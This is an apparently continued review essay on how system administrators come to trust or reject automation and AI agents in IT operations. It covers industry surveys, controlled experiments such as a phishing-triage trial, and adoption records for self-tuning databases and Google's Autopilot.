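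*Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (2022), a related paper, reports that practitioners want people "on the loop", supervising the software without taking part in every adaptation, so that people don't become a bottleneck. When practitioners named opportunities that industry had not yet exploited, ten mentioned autonomous operation and one mentioned the interaction between people and machines. Administrators who insist on approving each change want something different, because they are thinking about what happens when a feedback loop fails, while the engineers who design it are thinking about its speed.

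### Letting AI act without approval

The newest surveys cover AI in operations, including AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out a series of steps. The Uptime Institute's surveys are the most independent, since the institute does not sell AI tools for operations. Its respondents own or run data centres, and many are responsible for power and cooling, so only some of them are system administrators.

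Uptime Institute (2025) reported that most operators would allow AI to analyse sensor data and predict when equipment needed maintenance, but most would not allow it to change configurations or control equipment. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 800 owners and operators. Trust was again highest for lower-risk uses and, according to the trade publication Techstrong IT, much lower for automated configuration changes and autonomous control of equipment settings. In both years, trust dropped roughly at the point where tools go beyond recommend-only mode.

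Expectations fell over that year, although AI was improving quickly. The share of operators who saw better facility efficiency as a benefit dropped from 58% to 52%. According to Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026), the share who named fewer human errors as a potential benefit fell 11 percentage points to 40%. Techstrong IT describes this as a loss of confidence that AI reduces error, which slightly overstates the result, because respondents can leave out a benefit without denying that it exists. The institute is concerned that staff will lose skills as AI makes more of the decisions, which is Bainbridge's argument.

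Vendors' surveys give much more varied results. Grafana Labs' *AI in observability in 2026* (2026) covers people who work with observability software, which collects measurements and logs to show what a system is doing. Darktrace asked security professionals how much freedom AI had in their security operations centres. F5's *Your next SRE might be a machine* (2026) describes how organisations use AI to run their applications, and PagerDuty surveyed executives about AI agents.

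| Sponsor | What it sells | Who answered | Result on AI acting by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grafana Labs | Observability software | Over 1,300 practitioners and leaders | 77% see at least some value in it |
| Darktrace | AI security software | Security professionals | 14% let AI take some remedial actions without approval |
| F5 | Software that delivers and protects applications | Organisations | 66% let AI adjust policies and configurations automatically |
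| PagerDuty | Software for responding to incidents | 1,500 IT and business executives | 81% trust AI agents to act in a crisis |

These figures should not be averaged, nor the most convenient one picked, because they come from different questions. Grafana Labs asked how valuable it would be if AI could take autonomous actions, such as automatic repairs or "triggering workflows". A person can see value in that and still forbid it on her own production system. The 77% also includes 28% who called it only somewhat valuable. The news site IT Brief nevertheless reported that the 77% "backed" AI taking actions on their behalf.

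The comparisons within Grafana Labs' survey are more informative than its headline result. Respondents rated six possible uses of AI. Between 89% and 92% saw value in the five that only supply information or prepare something for a person to use, and 4% to 5% were sceptical of them. For the sixth, autonomous action, 15% were sceptical and another 8% saw no value. The same people rated all six uses, so neither the choice of sample nor general enthusiasm for AI can explain the difference.

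Respondents at small companies were more doubtful. At companies with up to 100 employees, 35% were sceptical of autonomous action or saw no value in it, compared with 16% at companies with more than 1,000. One possible explanation, based on Brown and Hellerstein's arithmetic, is that automation saves less work at a company with few machines. Almost all respondents (95%) said it was important for AI to show its reasoning, but that is easy to agree with. George also demanded an explanation, then accepted one he probably didn't understand.

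The gap between F5's 66% and Darktrace's 14% could be partly because the surveys covered different actions. F5 asked about adjustments that keep a service within its agreed performance targets, which could include adding capacity when traffic rises. Security software may respond to a suspected attack by cutting a machine off from the network, which interrupts somebody's work if the alarm is false. An organisation might also count itself in F5's 66% because one team uses one feature. If both results are roughly right, they fit the prediction that administrators let tools make changes that are easy to reverse and keep control of the rest. The evidence is weak, because the surveys also differed in their respondents and wording.

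Darktrace's other answers show that in 70% of cases AI could act once a person approved, and in 13% it only made recommendations. Both count as recommend-only mode.

The theories also predicted that managers would be keener on automation than the people on call. PagerDuty's 81% is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because the company reported only on executives, with no administrators for comparison. In Darktrace's survey, 18% of executives said their organisation gave AI a high degree of autonomy, against 14% of all respondents. But the question was about what the organisation already allowed, and Darktrace suspects the executives were mistaken about it.

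Human approval may be a weaker check than these surveys imply. Dynatrace, another observability vendor, reports in *The pulse of Agentic AI in 2026* that 72% of respondents use AI agents in IT operations and software delivery. It also reports that people verify 69% of the decisions agents make, and that 45% of organisations find it difficult to define when an agent needs approval to act. The 69% is presumably an estimate, and it doesn't measure how carefully people checked. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of AI agents in network and IT operations, warns that approval can fail through fatigue, time pressure or misplaced trust, and that repeated requests with little information encourage people to approve routinely. An administrator who approves requests without reading them relies on the agent almost as much as one who has turned approval off.

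### Who answers surveys

Nearly all these samples consist of volunteers. Hrebec and Stiber said that their results could not be generalised to any defined population. About 80% of Voronkov's respondents came from one Reddit forum. Grafana Labs collected some of its answers at its own events, which presumably attract few people who dislike its products.

Differences in response rates could explain some of these results more easily than others. Suppose administrators are evenly divided on a question, but those on one side are *k* times as likely to answer the survey. The answers will then split *k* to 1. For IBM's 81% to 4% on trustworthiness to come entirely from this effect, people who trusted the command line more would have to be about 20 times as likely to respond, which is hard to believe. For the firewall administrators' 60% to 32%, a factor of about 1.9 would be enough, and for the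 database administrators' 60% to 40%, a factor of 1.5. Differences that small could easily arise from where the researchers advertised.

The old finding about trust is better supported than the newer one about preference, at least for the kind of administrator who belonged to newsgroups and professional bodies in the early 2000s. It is unclear whether the finding about trust still holds, because Voronkov and colleagues did not repeat IBM's question. The AI surveys will go out of date much faster. Grafana Labs finished collecting answers in January 2026 and noted in March that AI models had already improved dramatically.

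### What people say and what they run

Even with a perfect sample, attitudes would be an uncertain guide to use. In the firewall survey, which measured both, preference predicted use well among people who preferred a graphical interface but rather poorly among those who preferred the command line. Only 7 of the 179 people in the first group mainly used the command line, while 30 of the 95 in the second mainly used a graphical interface. Some of those 30 may have had no choice, since an employer usually buys the firewall and its tools come with it.

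Self-managing features probably widen this gap. An administrator might sincerely say in a survey that she would never let AI change a configuration, even though DB2's memory tuner is already changing hers, because she may not think of the tuner as AI.

Surveys can also overstate trust. An executive who trusts agents to act in a crisis may never have had to leave one running during an outage. Researchers could test such opinions by following the same administrators for a year or two as they use an agent, recording what they say about it and what they let it do. The 2026 review of AI agents looked for studies devoted to people's long-term experience with a working agent and found none.

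## Experiments with people running simulated systems

Administrators who use a self-managing feature may also have easier workloads or more tolerant employers than those who don't, so comparing the two groups is rarely a fair test. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning administrators to work with or without a tool. Differences in skill and temperament then even out on average, so a large difference in results probably comes from the tool. The drawback is that researchers have to use systems nobody depends on.

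### Policies for a city and a shop

IBM's Almaden group, which had filmed administrators at work, also ran two experiments comparing manual control with policies, which are rules that a system follows by itself. The participants delegated individual actions to software, which the group had hardly ever seen anyone do in a data centre.

Campbell, Kandogan and colleagues (2005), in *Policity*, had people manage a simulated city through either a policy interface or a manual graphical one. Novices performed 50% better with policies, but their interaction workload, roughly the effort of operating the interface, was significantly higher. Self-managing tools are sold as a way to reduce work, so this result counts against them. The short laboratory session may partly explain it, since writing a policy takes effort at the start and saves effort for as long as the policy is in use. Because participants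 managed a city rather than a data centre, the study is better evidence about policies in general than about administrators.

The following year the group used a task closer to real administration, managing a simulated online shop. In *Policy-based Management of an E-commerce Business Simulation*, Kandogan, Campbell and colleagues (2006) found that policies improved both business and technical results overall. Very detailed policies marginally improved the technical results but made no significant difference to the business results.

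The order in which people used the two methods also affected their performance. They did significantly better with policies after practising manual control, but marginally worse with manual control after using policies. Practice at running the shop can't explain both results, because it should have helped whichever method came second. The researchers attributed the decline to the out-of-the-loop problem, the difficulty of taking over from automation. "Marginally" usually means that a difference fell just short of statistical significance, so the evidence for the decline is only suggestive.

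People who began with policies probably never learned how the shop worked underneath, unlike the experts in Bainbridge's argument, whose skills fade through disuse, since nobody could lose much expertise during an experiment. If so, the danger is greatest for recruits who join a team after the automation has arrived, and a sensible remedy would be to have them run things by hand first.

The experimenters also defined success for the people running the simulated shop, an advantage that real administrators lack. In their later field study of storage administrators, Kandogan and colleagues pointed out that real policies can conflict and that people sometimes have to override them to get the behaviour they want.

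### Mistakes on a test auction site

For *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services*, Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues (2004) at Rutgers University built an auction site modelled on eBay, with real servers and simulated customers. The site had two web servers, five application servers and a database. They asked 21 volunteers to maintain or repair it while a modified command line recorded everything they typed. Fourteen were graduate students, two were operations staff and five were professional programmers. In 43 runs, the volunteers made 42 mistakes, 19 of which immediately slowed the service. The most common were wrong settings (24) and incorrect restarts (14).

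The experts made mistakes in a large share of their runs, but they had also done most of the hardest tasks. Assigning tasks at random prevents this kind of confounding between expertise and task difficulty.

Some of the mistakes involved trusting a misleading message or ignoring an accurate one. When a web server crashed because of a bad configuration file, its log contained a suggestion to raise the limit on simultaneous clients, and some operators did so without considering whether that was the real problem. In another task, the researchers made the database's disk fail intermittently. Three of the four experts who tried it never found the cause, and two of those three had seen and ignored messages reporting the disk fault. A general measure of how much operators trusted log messages would not have predicted either kind of mistake.

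Nagaraja and colleagues proposed checking each change before it took effect. Their software isolated the altered server, sent it copies of real requests and compared its replies with those of a server known to be working. They estimated from recordings of the 42 mistakes that this would have caught 28, while ordinary testing on a separate copy would have caught 17. Many administrators also lack a good copy to test on. *Understanding and Validating Database System Administration* (Oliveira, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2006) reports a survey of 51 database administrators, 84% of whom tested their work in an environment that differed from the live one.

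Seven graduate students then used the checking software themselves in eight runs. They made nine mistakes, and the software caught six. One student had started a new web server with its default settings, which the software correctly rejected. He spent 35 minutes trying to configure the server, failed the check several more times and gave up. The rejections were all correct, but they didn't help him find the cause. An administrator in the same position at 3 a.m. might well bypass the check.

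The students were free to skip the check if they felt confident. Nagaraja and colleagues didn't report how often students skipped it, which would have been a direct measure of reliance.

The same group later took most of that freedom away. Oliveira, Tjang and colleagues (2010), in *Barricade*, tested software that blocks an operator's risky commands until the affected servers pass their tests. According to a slide presentation by Bianchini, Oliveira and colleagues, also called *Barricade*, the software guesses from the operator's commands which task is under way and calculates

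expected cost = chance that this is the task × chance of a mistake in it × cost of the mistake.

If the result exceeds a threshold, the software takes the servers offline and blocks the relevant commands and files. Only a "super-operator" can bypass it. In 49 runs on a test internet service, the software contained 39 of 43 mistakes, but these counts don't measure how the volunteers felt about being overridden. According to the slides, the system's goals include lowering labour costs by using less experienced operators, so experienced administrators could object to it even if they accepted the evaluation's results.

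### Accepting or rejecting an AI agent's verdict

The closest experimental measure of reliance comes from security work. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), a Microsoft employee, tested a Microsoft product on 167 professional security analysts. The analysts judged whether emails that staff had reported were malicious, a job much like that of the university security team the IBM group watched. Some analysts saw an AI agent's verdict on each email with a short reason, and a control group worked without the agent.

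The agent had classified all the original emails correctly, so Bono planted errors. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails included one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious, both with plausible reasons attached. Bono told the analysts who saw the agent's labels that the agent was right about 80% of the time when it called an email malicious and 95% of the time when it called one harmless.

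Of the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts, 46% missed the malicious email that it had labelled harmless, compared with 17% of the control group. The difference suggests overtrust, although the same analysts also raised far fewer false alarms. The table shows results for an average queue, calculated by multiplying Bono's published rates by the number of emails of each kind. The study awarded four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless one. The last row shows a hypothetical analyst who copies every verdict without looking at the emails.

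| Who decides | Malicious emails found, of 5 | False alarms, of 20 harmless emails | Points, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts without the agent | 4.1 | 7.1 | 29.3 |
| Analysts who saw its verdicts | 4.1 | 3.2 | 33.0 |
| Copying the agent | 4.0 | 1.0 | 35.0 |

The analysts would have scored higher if they had copied the agent. They caught about half of the malicious emails it had missed, but they also dismissed nearly as many of its correct warnings and added false alarms. By the study's scoring, they relied on the agent too little, even though nearly half of them missed its most dangerous error. Counting missed errors is therefore a poor way to measure excessive trust without also counting the correct advice that people rejected. The conclusion that the analysts relied on the agent too little depends on the scoring, because a company that could lose millions through one malicious email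 might willingly accept extra false alarms.

Bono also concluded that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. They spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group, and 54% of them accepted the planted false alarm, compared with 48% of the control group. That difference isn't statistically significant, but each analyst saw only one such error. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with a change in the acceptance rate between a 13-point fall and a 25-point rise, so the experiment could have missed a fair amount of rubber-stamping.

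The agent also sorted the queue, putting the emails it considered malicious first. Analysts may have relaxed when they reached the long run of supposedly harmless emails because of this order as well as the verdicts. Another group received the sorted queue without verdicts, and comparing the two groups' errors would help separate these explanations. Bono used the group without verdicts to study productivity but compared errors only with the control group.

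In the product, the agent closes the emails it labels harmless without showing them to an analyst, which makes it a self-managing feature. Bono defends this partly by arguing that analysts would mostly agree with the agent anyway. Analysts in the study agreed with most of its correct verdicts, but they also caught 54% of the planted misses. By the study's figures, an analyst who spent time reviewing the 20 emails labelled harmless would find about half a malicious email on average and raise nearly three false alarms.

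Explanations might help people reject bad advice while still accepting good advice. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judged simulated alerts with four styles of explanation. With only a display of the AI's confidence, participants were right 65% of the time and changed their initial judgement in 12% of cases. When they could also open a written reason, they were right 82% of the time and changed their judgement in 23% of cases. Their scores on a trust questionnaire rose from 54 to 78 out of 100.

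Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls that questionnaire score "trust calibration", but a higher score means more trust in the AI, whether or not that trust is warranted. The study is also small, with 96 decisions for each style, so the difference in changed judgements is about 11 decisions. Its most useful observation may be that novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically.

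### Better results without a measure of trust

Two other Microsoft trials involved administrators' ordinary work. For *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), Bono, Cheng and Lozano recruited 162 freelance identity administrators, who manage the rules for who may sign in to a company's systems and from which devices. Most had more than three years' experience. The half or so who could see an AI agent's suggestions were on average 48% more accurate than the others, and 43% faster after adjusting for accuracy.

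These gains are large, but they don't show how much the administrators trusted the agent. In the hardest task, participants had to find which recommended security rules were missing. On a scale from 0 to 1, those without the agent averaged 0.15 and those with it averaged 0.46. The agent may have made poor suggestions that people followed, or good ones that many people ignored. Either would produce a middling average, but the two problems call for opposite remedies. To learn which occurred, the researchers would have to record each suggestion and what the participant did with it. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure overreliance.

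The policy experiments also don't show whether participants trusted the automation. A novice who scored 50% higher with policies might have distrusted them throughout and used them because the experimenter had provided nothing else. Someone else might trust a policy completely and get poor results because the policy was bad. Performance depends on how good the automation is and how well people use it, and trust is only one influence on their use.

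In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, Bono and Xu (2024) did ask participants for their opinions. Those with Microsoft's AI assistant were about 35% more accurate at tasks such as diagnosing failed sign-ins, and said they would like to use it next time. Wanting to use it again is closer to trust, but about half of the 181 participants had less than a year's experience of managing devices. The assistant also only had to find and summarise information, so participants who wanted its help might still refuse to let it change a setting.

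### What is missing from the laboratory

In *Human-Aware Computer System Design*, Bianchini, Martin and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their Rutgers experiments. Sessions lasted an hour and three quarters on average, few experienced operators took part, the tasks were fairly simple, and nobody worked under the stress of a real outage or attack. The Microsoft trials recruited professionals by paying them, so the shortage of experienced operators is easier to overcome than the other limits.

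Blame is much harder to reproduce in a laboratory. In the identity trial, the fastest and most accurate tenth of participants earned $85 and others who finished in good faith earned at least $35, so a bad decision cost them $50 at most. They could read the test system but not change it, so they couldn't cause an outage. Laboratory participants face almost none of the personal risk that can lead an administrator to switch off a feature that has never failed, so they are probably more willing to accept a tool's advice than they would be on a production system.

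The sessions were also too short for Lee and See's feedback loop between distrust and disuse to develop. Bono told the analysts how accurate the agent was, which an administrator normally learns only through months of use. In most of the experiments, the researchers decided who would have the automation and when. A better test of trust would let operators switch a self-managing feature on and off over several weeks, make it do something unexpected and harmful partway through, and record who turned it back on.

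Bianchini and colleagues hoped to run a real service for at least a year with operators they had trained, to observe the effects of experience and stress. Five years later, the group was still using volunteers to test *Barricade*.

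## Records of use from self-tuning databases and automatic scaling

Cloud companies have long-term records that laboratory researchers lack, because they run self-managing features on real systems for years. They can see who switched a feature on, what it changed and how often it reversed its own changes. Most of the published accounts come from the engineers who built the feature, so they cover its performance in more detail than administrators' reasons for using or not using it. Whether a feature is on or off is also ambiguous evidence of trust. An administrator may leave it on because that is the default, or off because she has never heard of it, because her company's rules forbid it or because it doesn't work on her system.

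### How Azure creates an index

Like the index of a book, a database index lets the database go straight to the rows it needs instead of reading a whole table. But an index takes up space, and the database has to update it whenever the table changes, so having too many can slow the database down. In *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database*, Das, Grbic and colleagues call managing indexes challenging even for experts, and describe a service that does it automatically in Microsoft's cloud database.

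*Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* (2018), an article for administrators, explains the steps as they worked at the time:

1. Propose. The service watches a database's queries over a rolling window of seven days and looks for places where an index would have helped. It needs at least nine hours of data to make a proposal, and 12 hours of performance records for comparison.
2. Apply. It creates the index on the live database, but waits if the load is above 80% of capacity.
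3. Check. For up to three days, it compares the processor time of queries that use the index with their processor time before.
4. Revert. If the index has made performance worse, the service removes it. If the check finds no problem, the service does not review the index's performance again.

A separate option removes indexes that are exact duplicates or that no query has used for 90 days, even if a person created them. An index used only for the year-end accounts could meet that second condition every spring. The administrator would know its purpose, but the service has only the usage figures.

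The service skips the rehearsals that IBM's researchers saw database administrators insist on. It relies instead on undoing harmful changes, so the speed of undoing them is important. Microsoft reported that an early update cut the time needed to react to a harmful change from about 12 hours to an hour or less. By the break-even rule, an administrator can tolerate a higher chance of a surprise if it does less harm.

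*Understanding and Detecting Query Performance Regression in Practical Index Tuning* (Wu, Dutt and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that Microsoft's automatic indexing service had to revert about 11% of the indexes it created because they slowed queries down. Microsoft's documentation calls such a slowdown "unlikely", which understates the risk. If each index carries that risk independently, an administrator who lets the service create ten has about a 69% chance of seeing at least one reverted. Her trust may depend less on the percentage than on whether she sees a reverted index as a failure or as evidence that the checks work.

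Wu and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, also explain why the mistakes happen. Before creating an index, a tuner uses the database's estimate of how fast each query would run with it. The database often underestimates how many rows a query will handle. With the new index, it may choose a method that repeats a search for every row, which is fast for ten rows but very slow for a million.

In one laboratory test, 724 queries from 14 workloads were tuned one at a time. Total running time fell by 47%, from 5.44 hours to 2.88, and only 46 queries became significantly slower. But one workload accounted for more than four fifths of the time saved, and three of the 14 took longer overall. The test had no undo step, so the live service should do better. Still, an administrator responsible for one of those three workloads could have good reason to reject the feature, even if its maker can truthfully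 call it a success.

### A default that changed twice

Automatic indexing became available in 2016, but administrators had to turn it on. Microsoft's *Automatic tuning will be a new default* announced that the company would start enabling automatic tuning for everyone on 15 January 2018. Administrators received a notice and could opt out. In March 2020, Microsoft announced new default settings. By 2024, Microsoft's *Automatic tuning in Azure SQL Database and Azure SQL Managed Instance* listed creating and dropping indexes as off by default, and a related feature that corrects query plans as on.

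A new database on default settings would probably have counted as a user of automatic indexing in 2019 and as a non-user in 2024, although nobody had made a decision about it. Any figure for the share of databases that let the service act therefore depends heavily on its date. A more useful record would separate people who changed the setting from those who left it alone, and would show what happened on the first group's databases just before the change.

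Some customers relied on the service because they had no realistic alternative. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence tunes Azure SQL Databases* describes the software company SnelStart, which gave each business it served a separate database and ended up with 28,000, too many to tune by hand. The company had given them all the same indexes, chosen to cover every possible use, so most databases had indexes they didn't need. Since SnelStart's alternative was no individual tuning at all, even a mediocre tuner might be good enough. This is a vendor's story about a satisfied customer, but administrators gave Li and colleagues a similar reason when they said they had too many machines to update by hand.

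### One consultant's test

In *What does Azure SQL DB Automatic Index Tuning actually do, and when?* (2019), the consultant Brent Ozar describes a demanding trial of the feature. He took a copy of the database of the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, with only the most basic index on each table, and ran 20 simultaneous streams of queries against it overnight. He had designed the queries to mislead his students.

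The service proposed three indexes, and Ozar thought all of them were good choices. For one of the indexes, the service had sensibly merged two overlapping suggestions from the database's built-in adviser. Azure's control panel displayed an index as "Executing" for hours, but the index did not exist and nothing was creating it. Ozar guessed that the service was waiting for a quiet period, so he stopped his queries, and about half an hour later the index appeared.

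He had also set up a log to record who changed which index and when, but it captured none of the service's changes. One reader, half joking, felt "violated" by this. Troubleshooters usually begin by finding out what has changed, and an administrator would now have to look in two places. The service keeps a history of its own actions, but according to Microsoft's documentation it lasts only 21 days unless the customer exports it.

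About six hours after he restarted the queries, the service had finished checking two of the three indexes. Its report on one of them showed that two queries had become faster and one slower, but did not identify the slower one. The service kept that index. The 11% of indexes it reverts therefore leaves out some indexes that make a query worse.

Ozar still loved the feature, and thought it checked its changes far better than most database administrators do. He makes his living partly by teaching people to tune indexes by hand, so he had little commercial reason to flatter it. He recommended it especially for databases that no administrator looks after. However, his trial tested the feature's quality and required little real trust from him, since no customers depended on the database and nobody would have called him at night if it failed.

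### Reasons for leaving it off

Some database researchers argue that fully self-managing databases cannot succeed without administrators' trust, and they consider the lack of it a major obstacle alongside the technical ones. This is plausible, and the cautious answers in the surveys of database administrators fit it. But several people who commented on Ozar's trial liked the feature and still couldn't use it.

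| Reason for leaving automatic indexing off | What might remove the obstacle |
|---|---|
| The company's release software rebuilds the live database from a master copy and deletes any index that isn't in the master | Release software that ignores automatic indexes or copies them back |
| Every change to a live database needs approval | Standing approval for changes that the service can undo |
| The supplier of the application might refuse support if the indexes change | The supplier's permission |
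| Test and live databases must match, or nobody can reproduce a fault | Copying each new index to the test systems |
| An index can make a badly written query fast enough that nobody notices the mistake | Better advice about the query itself |

Only the last reason concerns the quality of the service's decisions. The reader who gave it described a query that joins two tables on only half of the necessary key and so returns too many rows. An automatic index would make the query return the wrong answer faster. The query would then drop off the list of slow queries, where an administrator might have found it.

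These are the views of a few people who chose to comment on a blog, so they can't show how common each reason is. They do show that people can leave the setting off and still think well of the tool. One reader with a release pipeline found the recommendations very helpful and considered a weekly report of them, so that the team could create the indexes in development and move them through the usual stages. Another found the recommendations useful but said applying them automatically might not be allowed at all.

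Azure SQL Database can recommend index changes without applying them automatically. *Automatic Index Management in Azure SQL Database* reports that an administrator who presses the "Apply" button gets the same checking and automatic undo as with the fully automatic setting. If she copies the recommended command and runs it herself, perhaps to fit it into her change window, she has more control but gets neither protection. The article recommends a "trust but verify" approach and suggests that people who aren't ready to hand over control should at least read the recommendations regularly.

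Microsoft did respond to the way administrators work. Its *Automatic tuning introduces automatic plan correction and T-SQL management* announced in 2017 that people could control the features and read their history through scripts, and it introduced a flag that marks which indexes the service created. These changes do not meet two requests that appear in Ozar's post or the comments below it: to see which queries an index has harmed, and to exclude particular tables.

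### Switched on and doing nothing

Ozar was much less pleased with the related feature, plan correction. A query plan is the method a database chooses to run a query. If the database switches to a new plan and the query slows down, the feature is supposed to restore the old one. He slowed a query from less than a second to more than 30 seconds with the feature on in *I Must Be an Idiot*, a 2024 post from Brent Ozar Unlimited. The feature did nothing, as in his earlier attempts over several years.

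Another consultant got the feature to work, but only after the query had run badly about 20 times. A reader pointed out a threshold deep in the documentation, which requires an estimated saving of more than ten seconds of processor time. The feature may have been working as designed, waiting for enough evidence before it acted, but an administrator watching a slow query cannot tell that delay from a failure.

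Other readers had different experiences with the same setting. One said the feature had corrected more than 60 queries on a database. Another enabled it on a production system and found, after a week or two, that the processors were running at 100% and the system was unusable. Switching the feature off solved the problem at once. That reader suspected a conflict with a disabled component and asked whether anyone else had seen the problem. As with patches, asking other users is a way to keep learning about a feature after switching it off.

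Counting the databases that have plan correction turned on would give Ozar's idle test database the same weight as the one with 60 corrections. Since plan correction is on by default in Azure, the count would probably also include many databases whose administrators have never heard of it.

### Testing where users cannot see

*Automatic Indexing in Oracle*, a 2025 paper by Chakkappen, Kunjibettu and colleagues, most of them Oracle employees, describes a more cautious design, which tests an index on the live database before any user's query can use it. A background task, which has a cap on its computing power and can run every 15 minutes, builds hidden indexes and tries recent demanding queries on them. If a query improves by more than a set threshold, the task makes its index visible.

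If an index helps most queries but slows one down, Oracle's automatic indexing keeps the index and returns that query to its old plan. Administrators can also exclude specific tables from automatic indexing.

The paper rejects administrators' usual safeguard, testing on a full copy of the database. A copy of a large database is expensive to store and keep up to date, and it is hard to record all activity on the live system and replay it faithfully. If a test leaves out the commands that add or change data, for instance, it will miss the extra work of updating the index. The argument is good, though it comes from a company that wants customers to use its software directly on their live databases. The feature improved performance by 15% on a customer's workload, but that result doesn't show how willing administrators are to use it.

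### A bank that tuned copies

In *An Inquiry into Machine Learning-based Automatic Configuration Tuning Services*, Van Aken, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested a service called OtterTune on an Oracle database at Société Générale, a multinational bank. OtterTune uses machine learning to adjust a database's configuration settings, of which Oracle has more than 400. The researchers came from two universities, the bank and OtterTune.

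The database supported the system the bank's staff use to report and track IT problems. The researchers let OtterTune change the settings on five copies of the database but not on the live one. They recorded two hours of real queries and replayed ten minutes of them after every change. Each tuning session covered 150 configurations and lasted three to five days.

The best configurations performed about 45% better than the one the bank's skilled administrators had prepared. Three changes mattered most: increasing the main memory cache from 4 GB to between 20 and 30 GB, enlarging a second cache, and planning queries with the methods of the database's current version instead of an older one. An expert could have made all three by hand in a few minutes, but would have needed time to find out that they were worth making. The administrators may have kept the older planning methods deliberately,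 to avoid surprises after an upgrade, although that is a guess.

Tuning still required a great deal of human work. An administrator chose the 40 settings that OtterTune could adjust and ranked them by likely importance. The 45% gain came from tuning only the top ten. In another set of trials, which Van Aken and colleagues describe as removing the human entirely, the software ranked the settings instead. With ten settings, the best methods produced gains of about 40%, but the others produced only 17% to 26%. With 20 settings, the best gain was 27%, and one method did not improve on the bank's configuration. Unusually noisy storage was partly responsible.

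Even those trials were not free of human judgement, because the software had learned its ranking from the earlier trials, in which the administrator had chosen the settings. People also did the following work:

- They chose the goal, which was to minimise the total time the database spends serving requests. The bank's administrators preferred this measure.
- They decided when to give up on a slow trial, and settled on 45 minutes.
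- They taught the software to recognise settings that stopped the database from starting or crashed it later, which meant reading Oracle's error logs.
- They traced a slowdown that occurred every evening to a routine maintenance task, and disabled the task during the experiment.
- They needed the approval of everyone with a stake in the database, and equipment similar to the live system's.

Van Aken and colleagues warn that an organisation has to weigh such hidden costs against the gain. Brown and Hellerstein had found the same kind of cost in automated installation 16 years earlier.

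This method of tuning has to be kept away from the live database, so the bank's decision to do so is not in itself evidence of distrust. The software learns by trying configurations, some of which perform terribly. Depending on the learning method, the researchers had to cancel between about 2% and 27% of the replays because ten minutes' worth of queries had taken more than 45 minutes. In a session of 150 trials, that is roughly 3 to 40 failures. Each would have been a serious slowdown or an outage on the live system, so even an administrator who completely trusted the final configuration would have wanted the learning to happen elsewhere.

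The study also shows how hard it is to judge a tuner from everyday experience. With identical settings and queries, a single machine's performance varied by up to a factor of four over six months, apparently because it shared storage with other systems. The researchers therefore ran each final configuration nine times, on three machines, before comparing them. An administrator can't do that on a live system, so she may blame a tuner for a slowdown that other systems caused, or credit it with an improvement it didn't produce.

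### Google's Autopilot

The largest published record of adoption comes from Google. An engineer who runs a program on Google's internal servers must set limits on its memory and processing power. Google calls the program a job and each running copy of it a task. The system may kill a task that exceeds its memory limit, but if the limit is too high, the company pays for memory that nobody uses.

The engineer suffers when a job's resource limit is too low, and mostly the company suffers when it is too high, so engineers ask for far more than they need. Google charges teams for what they reserve, but Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020) admit in *Autopilot* that this has only a limited effect, and they call the engineers' overestimates rational. They helped to build Autopilot, which sets the limits automatically at Google.

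In its simpler form, Autopilot bases a job's memory limit on its recent use, giving less weight to older measurements. The weight halves every 48 hours. For most jobs, the software picks a level at or near the peak, adds a safety margin of 10% to 15%, and then uses the highest recommendation of the past hour. A second form uses machine learning to choose among many simple rules according to how well each would have served the job in the past. Each rule looks for the limit with the lowest

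cost = (*a* × overruns) + (*b* × underruns) + a penalty for changing the limit.

An overrun is a measurement above the limit and an underrun is one below it. The weight *a* roughly represents the money Google loses when a service is slow, and *b* the money it spends on machines. An on-call engineer would choose a much larger *a*, because she has to deal with the overruns herself and someone else pays for the machines. Her preferred limit could therefore differ from Autopilot's even if both were based on the same facts.

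To measure the effect, Rzadca and colleagues followed 500 jobs that moved to Autopilot in the same month.

| For 500 jobs | Month before, limits set by people | Month after, limits set by Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of reserved memory left unused | 75% | 20% |
| Unused memory, measured in whole machines | 1,870 | 162 |
| Job-days with at least one task out of memory | 348 | 48 |

The jobs became cheaper and more reliable, even though tighter limits would normally cause more failures. The sample includes only jobs that moved successfully, though the researchers say that most do. They couldn't run a large randomised experiment because moving an important production job required its owner's explicit consent, which is also evidence of how much control the owners kept.

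Reliability was probably the better selling point. People rarely adjusted their limits. Google counted 334 changes in a month across 10,000 jobs with manual limits. Rzadca and colleagues assume each change takes half an hour, which makes 167 hours in total, or about one minute per job. Autopilot therefore saved the average owner hardly any work, though it saved the company a lot of money on machines. By the break-even rule, a feature that saves its user a minute a month is worth turning on only if it almost never causes trouble.

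Some owners had much more to gain from the tool, which gave them a personal reason to try it. One large service had needed about eight manual adjustments a month, and another about 12. At a third service, calls to on-call engineers fell from three a week to less than one, and the remaining calls were about unrelated problems.

### How Google won its engineers over

Autopilot's quality was not enough to get it widely adopted. Rzadca and colleagues say that adoption took significant effort, and the first of several measures they describe was testing each new version in stages. Engineers ran it on old records, then alongside the live system with its advice logged but not applied, then on a small fraction of users. They then released it to one group of machines at a time, with gaps of several hours, and could roll it back if something went wrong. They looked especially at the jobs it handled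 worst, which fits Lee and See's finding that automation's worst behaviour has the greatest influence on trust.

Google's standard monitoring page also showed the limits that Autopilot would have set for jobs that didn't use it. A job's owner could watch for weeks how Autopilot responded to busy days and new software versions, without risk. This weakens the feedback loop in which people who avoid a tool never learn whether it has improved.

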